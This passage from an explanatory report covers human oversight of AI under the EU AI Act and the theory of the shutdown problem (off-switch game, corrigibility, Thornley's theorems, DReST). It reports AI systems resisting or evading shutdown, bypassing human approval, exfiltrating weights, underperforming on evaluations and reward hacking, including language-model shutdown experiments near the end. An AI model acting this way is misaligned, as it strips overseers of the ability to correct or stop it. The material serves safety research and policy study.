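Remote assistance is less promising when it relies on the system to request help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't request it, and neither will an agent that mistakes a fake invoice for a real one. Recalls work only where someone controls every copy of the software, as Waymo does with its fleet, so they won't work for a model whose weights the developer has published.

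## The EU AI Act: human oversight required by law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers nearly every kind of AI, unlike California's rules, which cover one kind of machine on public roads. The Act requires human oversight for riskier uses. This oversight includes control in the sense given earlier, because the overseer must be able to stop the system.

### Rules by use and by market placement

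The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices and classes certain other uses as "high-risk". Systems can be high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products or because their use is listed in Annex III. The list includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

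Paying invoices isn't on that list, so the Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems wouldn't cover the office agent from the earlier examples, however autonomous it is. If the firm told the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent would become a high-risk system. The firm might then take on the legal duties of the company that built the agent, because the firm changed the agent's purpose.

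The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Most of the provider's duties begin when it first supplies the system in the EU, which the Act calls placing it on the market, or when it puts the system into service, which includes starting to use it itself.

### Article 14 in a hiring office

Suppose a software company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to choose 20 of 400 applicants to interview. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires the company to design the system so that a recruiter can oversee it effectively.

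The recruiter must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. Suppose it marks down anyone with an employment gap. The recruiter won't see this in the top 20 names, because the people it harmed are among the other 380. The recruiter must also be able to interpret the ranking. A score of 82 might mean that an applicant suits the job, or only that they resemble people the firm hired before. And the recruiter must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

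Article 14 also requires that the recruiter be able to act on the problems they notice. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the ranking, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Here, a safe state might mean that the software keeps every application and sends no rejection letters.

The software company can build these measures into the product "when technically feasible", or specify measures for the employer to carry out. *Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that AI is being used to help make decisions about them. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform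 the software company and the authorities.

Neither article specifies how much time the recruiter should get. At three minutes each, reading all 400 applications takes 20 hours. An employer that bought the software to save those hours might allow one hour for checking, which is enough for 20 applications. Reading the top 20 would teach the recruiter almost nothing about mistaken rejections. A random 20 from the rejected pile would almost certainly include cases of a fault that affects a third of those applicants, but would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any case of a fault that affects one in a hundred. Even if the sample included a case, the recruiter would still have to recognise the fault.

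In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. The provider has to enable the recruiter to be aware of the bias, but the employer decides how many applications the recruiter handles in an hour and whether a recruiter who often disagrees with the software is thanked or told to speed up.

### Can the reviewer do the job?

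Manheim and Homewood point out that the Act relies on human oversight being effective, and that its supporters have asserted this without evidence. There is considerable evidence that people find this kind of oversight difficult.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Because designers consider people unreliable, they automate what they can and leave people the rest, including watching for failures. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even a motivated person can no longer pay proper attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators also lose their skills through lack of practice, although they need them most when the automation fails. So a more reliable machine can leave its operator less prepared for the rare failure. A recruiter who has hardly read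 an application for a year will be worse at telling whether a ranking makes sense.

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and then takes the blame for its mistakes. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

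*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the hiring example. In the experiment, 528 people chose among job candidates for 16 occupations, across 1,526 scenarios. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and signalled race through names and group memberships. People who had no AI help, or help from an unbiased AI, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured candidates of one race, people favoured them too, in up to 90% of cases. Some people followed the AI's bias even though they thought its recommendations were poor. The participants were not filling real vacancies, so the 90% figure may not apply to professional recruiters, who have to work with the people they hire.

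The usual reply is that these reviewers fail because organisations give them an impossible job. Liu and Xu argue that control requires people who understand the system and have enough time to make an informed choice and the authority to reject its output. If a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, for example, the system must let the doctor change it and must then use the corrected version. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human reviewer can provide effective control, but only if the designers plan for it and can argue substantively that their design achieves it. Wilson and colleagues found some support for this reply. People who took a test of their unconscious associations before screening were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status.

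Training alone probably isn't enough, though. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult sound advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the other, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial shows that trained people with the authority to ignore bad advice can still follow it, but it can't show how much the training helped, since every doctor had it.

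A regulator could test reviewers in the same way, by slipping known errors into the recruiter's queue and counting how many the recruiter catches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the tradeoff between such tests, which are expensive and depend on the setting, and checklists, which are simple but may not show whether the oversight works. For example, an employer could satisfy a checklist with a training certificate and a job description.

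### Duties for the most capable models

A general-purpose model might be used in hiring software, a payments agent or a laboratory, and its developer can't foresee every use. The Act therefore places some duties on developers regardless of how their models are used, with the strictest reserved for models that have "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can fall into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

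Under Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing the models, placing them on the market or using them. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives most of the detail. Nearly 1,000 people took part in drafting the full Code, as Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Signing the Code is voluntary and isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but the Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign.

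Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer that has signed therefore can't leave out loss of control just because it thinks the risk is far-fetched. The Code's definition of loss of control is quoted earlier.

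For each of these risks, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model's capabilities and propensities, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A loss-of-control scenario might describe a model copying its weights to an outside server. The developer must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain which tiers are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or its safeguards fail. The drafters were aware that models might interfere with the tests, since the Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms.

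If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model before continuing to develop, use or release it. Possible safeguards range from filtering the training data to limiting access to vetted users.

The developer records all this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials don't have to rely on the developer's summary. It must also describe how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models, which would give officials some information about the AI overseers that worried the Singapore group.

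A model can become dangerous before its release, so signatories run lighter tests during training at points they have chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation. They carry out at least one full assessment before release and normally send the AI Office the report by the release date. Afterwards they monitor the model and, for their most capable models, generally update the report every six months. Once they learn that their model was involved, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. Under the Code, a model's removal of its own weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

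### Research, testing and internal use

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A separate exclusion covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The aim, according to Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), is to support innovation and respect scientific freedom.

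This makes sense for hiring software, because a ranking that no employer uses can't harm job applicants, but it makes less sense for an agent with internet access, which can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

The model duties narrow the gap, since Article 55 covers risks from development and the Code requires some tests during training. How far they narrow it depends partly on whether internal use counts as deployment. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act starts to apply once a developer deploys a system internally, while training and experiments before that point stay outside it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports a similar reading. When a developer builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model normally counts as being on the market. An exception for some purely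 internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Suppose a developer's engineers start using an unreleased frontier model as a coding agent in March, and customers get it in September. If the March use counts as placing the model on the market, the full assessment is due before March. If it doesn't, the developer might have done only the lighter tests to cover those six months. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule authoritatively on whether such internal use counts.

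California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give the office in writing. SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the EU's rule, but it mainly requires disclosure and has no equivalent of the commitment in the EU's Code not to proceed while the risk is unacceptable.

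### What applies in December 2026

Most of the rules in the hiring example aren't in force yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes that the regulation left in place the duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
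| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Office enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 for new models, 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
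| Articles 14 and 26, for safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that weren't ready. Without standards, a software company would have to guess what "effectively overseen" means for its product.

Even in December 2027, Article 14 won't cover all hiring software. A company that has already sold a type and model can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities that use older systems have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption for existing products gives companies a reason to release new ones before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor.

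The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 will still require a trained overseer for high-risk systems.

### What engineers have to supply

A law can require a stop button, a trained reviewer and a report. Inspectors can test the button, check the reviewer's training records and see whether the report arrived on time. But the law can't make a model understandable to its reviewer, or ensure that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in tests. Legislators have to assume that engineers can do both.

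Engineers mostly know how to build logs, overrides and off switches for hiring software, so the weak point is likely to be the recruiter who oversees it. It would probably help to give recruiters more time, show them a sample of rejected applications and regularly check whether they catch planted errors. None of these requires new research.

The European Commission's Code repeatedly asks for "state-of-the-art" methods, but for the most capable models, the best available method may not be good enough. The Code's examples of safeguards include techniques that give high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, and defences against a model that subverts its other safeguards. Developers can't simply install the techniques that give guarantees because, as the Singapore Consensus acknowledged, nobody can yet give strong formal assurances about a frontier model.

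Under the Code, a developer must not proceed if no safeguard is good enough. Developers can follow that rule without any scientific breakthrough, which is the best argument that governance can work before the research succeeds. But the developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, using tests that the model may be able to distinguish from real use.

A stop button, too, protects people only if the system does not block its use. Nothing would lead hiring software to interfere, but a more capable agent might do so, for the reasons Russell and colleagues gave in 2015.

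## The off-switch game and the shutdown problem

In 2015, Russell and colleagues argued informally that a capable agent might avoid shutdown. Researchers have since built small mathematical models of this situation. The models are too simple to predict what a real system will do, but they make the argument's assumptions explicit and have exposed flaws in several designs that look as if they should work. An agent in these models is a program that ranks possible outcomes and picks the action with the best prospects, so "prefers" means "ranks higher".

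### A reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose the office agent's only goal is to pay as many correct invoices as it can by Friday, and on Wednesday the manager decides to switch it off. The agent will pay 200 more invoices if it keeps running and none if it stops, so it will block the switch if it can. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same agent would shut down willingly if that got more invoices paid.

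The argument applies to many goals besides paying invoices. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an example from Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter a room on the left or one on the right, or shut down for good. Only the rooms lead to further options, so agents will tend to choose a room.

This describes possible goals, but not which of them training produces. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to address that question in 2023. They assumed that training determines what an agent does only in situations it has met, and that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits those situations. If a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely function that favours avoiding shutdown, provided the agent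 gives enough weight to future rewards. As the number of such states grows, the probability that the agent chooses shutdown approaches zero.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that a model is equally likely to learn any lesson from training. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. This is a good objection to the probability estimate. The agent that ran to the coin's old location shows that training can teach the wrong lesson, but not that every lesson is equally likely.

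### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) looked for a design that gives a robot a reason not to disable its off switch. Their game has one human, one robot and one proposed action, which is worth some amount U to the human. U is negative if the action would do harm. The robot aims to get the best result for the human, but it knows only how probable different values of U are. The human knows U, although she couldn't have written down all her preferences in advance.

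The robot moves first and has three choices:

- **Act** immediately, bypassing the human. The result is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** The result is worth 0.
- **Defer**, by telling the human what it plans and waiting. If she allows the action, the result is worth U. If she switches the robot off, it is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it, which yields 0, when U is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields max(U, 0), and the average of this, weighted by the robot's probabilities, is E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot doesn't consult her, it has to choose between acting and switching off without knowing U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0).

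Deferring is never worse. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold on average, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0. It follows that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

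For example, the office agent might consider paying a new supplier early to get a discount. The payment is worth +10 if the supplier is genuine and −20 if it is a fraud, and the manager knows which.

| Chance of +10 | Chance of −20 | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

In the doubtful case, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so without the manager the agent should switch itself off. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the manager lets only the good payment through. In the confident case, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5, because deferring avoids a 5% chance of losing 20, so even an agent that is almost sure it is right does better by deferring.

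This works because the agent treats the manager's decision as evidence about U. If shutdowns came at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting immediately and switching itself off. If the agent were already certain of U, it would learn nothing by waiting, so waiting could at best match the better of those two options.

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game, a model in which an AI tries to maximise a human's payoff without knowing exactly what it is. The AI has to learn about the payoff from what the human does, including giving orders and corrections. The game has no separate rule requiring the AI to let itself be switched off.

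### When the human makes mistakes

Real managers aren't perfectly rational. Suppose that in the confident case the manager errs 10% of the time in each direction, so that she stops one good payment in ten and allows one bad payment in ten. Deferring is then worth

0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.55 − 0.1 = 8.45.

Acting is worth 8.5, so the agent now does slightly better by bypassing her. With an error rate of e, deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, which equals 8.5 when e is about 9.5%. Most of the loss from her errors comes from stopping good payments, since the agent expects nearly all payments to be good. In the doubtful case, deferring is still best until her error rate reaches about 43%.

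Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic pattern of errors, in which the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake. They also let the robot's belief about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human's choices track the action's real value, and less when it has a strong opinion and she often overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

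This is sensible for toddlers, but it makes the game less reassuring about very capable systems. As an AI gets better at predicting what people want, σ² shrinks but people still make mistakes, so the AI has less reason to defer. That may be fine if its confidence is justified, but it will bypass people just as readily if its confidence is misplaced.

Designers could program a robot to have more doubt than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

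### When the robot has the wrong goal

A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues raised this objection in *Corrigibility* (2015), before the off-switch game existed. They imagined a machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers plan to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine might be quite uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would try to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

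Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a similar point with a numerical example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot calculates the risky action's worth as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ.

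In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, while the most she can gain in any case is 2, so she would be better off without the robot. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that it should carry on.

The result changes if engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works, the faulty version will take it, and the losses return.

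Carey doesn't dispute the mathematics of the off-switch game, but objects that its guarantee depends on the robot having the right model of what people value, while people most need a switch when something in the robot has gone wrong. The stop buttons that EU law requires for high-risk systems are meant for the same situation. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that overrides everything else, in a system with no incentive to remove it. The Singapore companion report similarly advises keeping the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning.

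The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether deference based on uncertainty is desirable or a flaw. The answer probably depends on whether you worry more about bad instructions from humans or errors in the system's code. For a system that could do irreversible damage, Carey's view seems safer to build on because it needs fewer parts of the system to be correct.

### When each side knows something different

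In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. This is unlikely when the agent reads thousands of documents an hour. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side have private information. They found that even when the human is perfectly rational and the AI is helpful, the two can do best if the AI sometimes bypasses the switch.

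In one of their examples, an AI assistant obtains some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant can see whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type, but the user can't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
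|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. If the user has version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average and the user should refuse, while with version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average and the user should agree. Overall, always asking is worth 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern. With legacy code, they get +3 or −1. With modern code, they get +5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the user switches the assistant off. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4, which is higher than under any other policy.

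The assistant and the user get the same payoff here, so the assistant isn't working against her. But if she sees it bypass the switch, she can't easily tell whether it had a good reason or malfunctioned.

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to say which type of code it has. The user could then approve only the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the AI can always defer if it is able to tell the human everything it has observed. But they also construct cases in which giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the best policy defer less often. A firm therefore can't assume that a slightly better dashboard will make its agent defer more often.

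All these results also assume that asking costs the firm nothing. In the confident payment example, deferring gains only 1, so the agent should stop asking if each interruption costs more than that. With a clerk who can check only 40 of 400 payments an hour, the cost would soon exceed 1.

### Corrigibility and the trouble with indifference

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts correction even when its goals are wrong. They called such an agent corrigible and listed four requirements. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a stop button, or at least report them. And it must preserve people's ability to correct both it and any new agents it creates.

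One approach is to penalise an agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues thought this would merely encourage the agent to search for methods the penalty didn't cover, and they wanted an agent with no reason to search for them.

They therefore looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. This is difficult even in theory. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutdown is worth 15 instead, the agent has a reason to get people to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly.

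Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson would accept that second incentive. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), they propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escapes control, it will switch itself off instead of harming people. They argue that the risk of the AI manipulating people into pressing the button is not so serious.

The alternative is to make the two outcomes exactly equal. Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for whatever it loses by shutting down. Write N for the agent's normal utility and S for its utility from shutting down properly. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a correction

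f = E[N | not pressed] − E[S | pressed].

The expected total is then E[N | not pressed] with or without a press, so the agent can't gain by changing the probability of a press. It still shuts down when one occurs.

But the agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it writes software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the stop button takes a little extra work, which the agent won't do because the correction cancels any penalty for machines that keep going. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) rules out this loophole by defining a system as shut down only if all its subagents have shut down too.

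The correction can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. If a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | not pressed] rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. In a more serious setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever it loses.

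Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open. They used the button as a toy model of correction in general, and they doubted that the eventual solution would resemble theirs.

### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later asked whether these failures were specific to the utility functions that Soares and colleagues had tried. His paper *The shutdown problem* (2024) sets the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

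In Thornley's basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Each option is a lottery, meaning a set of possible futures with probabilities attached. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts its own next choice.
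- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between prospects that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a better chance of getting the lottery it likes more.

The first theorem is that such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause it if it prefers to shut down. For example, if running is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 4 and the chance of a press is 50%, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7. Cutting that chance to 10% raises the expected value to 9.4. Thornley's proof doesn't need numerical values like these, so it covers more kinds of agent than the theorems of Soares and colleagues.

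An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have one. The theorem also assumes completeness, which means that given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefer more facts when runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can rank at most 6 of these pairs equal, because each short run can tie with only one long run. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to interfere with the button.

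The third theorem suggests that a patient agent will often interfere with its shutdown even when it must give up something it values to do so. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it shuts down today or runs through tomorrow without finding anything. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent tomorrow's shutdown and find 101. Less patient agents would give up less, but they would also be worse at any job that requires planning.

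Thornley treats these theorems as a guide for designers, who must make an agent break at least one of the conditions. The theorems don't prove that a safe and useful agent is impossible. One obvious approach is to train the agent to dislike manipulating the button, but Thornley doubts that this is enough, because an agent that learns not to block a person's path to the button may not have learned anything about decoy buttons, misleading arguments or threats. Even a general dislike of manipulation might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

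Thorstad objects that the agent in Thornley's model hasn't received a request to stop. Such a request can change what an agent does, just as a dog may drop food it wants to eat when told to. An urgent request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's preferences will also give weight to the request itself. Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether agents would defy such a request when the result would be an existential catastrophe, which is far more extreme than failing to do everything people want.

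This is a fair criticism of any argument that goes straight from the theorems to catastrophe. But Thorstad's reply depends on the agent caring about people and understanding the request correctly, and Carey's example of a faulty robot shows how a single sign error can prevent that. We can't learn from the theorems how often training will produce such an agent.

### Incomplete preferences

Thornley has tried to escape the problem by giving up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences has gaps, meaning pairs of options that it neither ranks nor considers equal. People have such gaps too. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music probably still can't choose if the law firm offers another $100 a year. If they had considered the careers exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made them choose law.

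In Thornley's proposal, the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finder would prefer 5 facts to 4 if both runs were the same length, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one. The second theorem then no longer implies that the agent cares about the button. The third doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the agent compares shutting down today with shutting down later.

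Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others (2026), who trained small agents to behave this way. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The training scheme, called DReST, encouraged them to vary the length of their runs while collecting as many coins as possible in each.

Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

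Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) log₂ Pr(length).

When a run can have two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, an agent that chooses one of them 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and an agent that always chooses the same length scores 0. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

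Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a drawback. Suppose the agent has two moves, or five if it presses the button, and needs all five to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets both. A DReST agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

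This drawback may be acceptable where people decide how long the agent runs, since a firm that wants its invoices paid can leave the agent on. It is harder to accept for an agent that has to keep itself running, for example by renewing its own server contract. In a grid, an agent can avoid shutdown with a single move, but an office agent could do it in ways that its designers haven't thought of.

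*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with uncertainty. It models shutdown as a kind of assistance game in which the human sends a shutdown instruction along with other preferences.

### Provable corrigibility and undecidability

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the agent's single utility function with five separate scores: for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. The weights put the scores in strict order, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch.

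Nayebi proved that such an agent is corrigible in the partially observable off-switch game. A further theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It bounds the probability that the agent breaks a safety rule, allowing for small errors in learning the scores and in planning.

This improves on the 2015 attempts because the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent concluding that deferring serves its task. But the guarantee still holds only if each score is nearly right. Developers would have to train a score for "keeps the switch accessible" that also covers decoy buttons and misleading arguments, which is the difficulty Thornley raised.

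Nayebi also proved that if attackers can modify an agent in any way they like, no algorithm can always determine whether the modified agent will ever break the rules. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually finishes or runs forever.

For any program P, we can write an agent that runs P, disables its own off switch if P finishes, and does nothing else. A perfect test for whether an agent will ever disable its off switch would therefore also show whether P finishes. Turing proved that no method can do this for every P, so the perfect test can't exist.

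Engineers may still be able to verify a particular system despite this undecidability result. If an agent's program has no way to reach the switch, an engineer may be able to prove that, much as researchers proved properties of seL4. A test that sometimes returns "don't know" can also be useful, because developers can stick to programs it can handle. The obstacle also disappears if the question covers only a limited number of steps, and Nayebi describes an efficient way to certify an agent's safety over such a period.

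Engineers can't verify today's frontier models because they don't know how to express "won't interfere with oversight" as a precise property of billions of learned numbers, not because of undecidability.

### Shutdown experiments with language models

The theorems describe agents with well-defined preferences, but a language model acquires its tendencies in training, which may teach it to seek reward instead. In experiments, some language models have interfered with shutdown or carried on after a request to stop, occasionally even after verifying that the request was genuine (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, *ShutdownMod*, 2026). Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from conflicting instructions. Thorstad reports that Google DeepMind researchers eliminated it in one set of tests by making the instructions clearer. An agent that won't stop is a problem for its manager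 whatever the cause, but clearer instructions won't remove an incentive to keep running.

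## Weaker overseers judging stronger systems

In the off-switch game, the human knows whether the robot's plan is good, but people who supervise real AI systems often don't. Suppose the firm asks its agent to rewrite the payment software, and the agent delivers 30,000 lines of code the same afternoon. The manager must approve the program, but she couldn't have written it and doesn't have weeks to read it. She can test it on last month's invoices, but even if it pays them all correctly, it may contain a mistake that only rarely affects a payment, or a line that diverts the money whenever an invoice has a particular reference number.

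Scalable oversight is meant for reviewers in the manager's position. Maja Trębacz of OpenAI, in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described the aim as making people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. This is the problem of requisite variety again, and here judgement is scarce. This scarcity can also lead to reward hacking if developers train a model on ratings from reviewers who can't tell good code from code that only looks right.

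### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In the firm's case, one copy of the model would defend the new program, and another would be rewarded for finding the line that diverts the money. The manager would then need to understand only that line.

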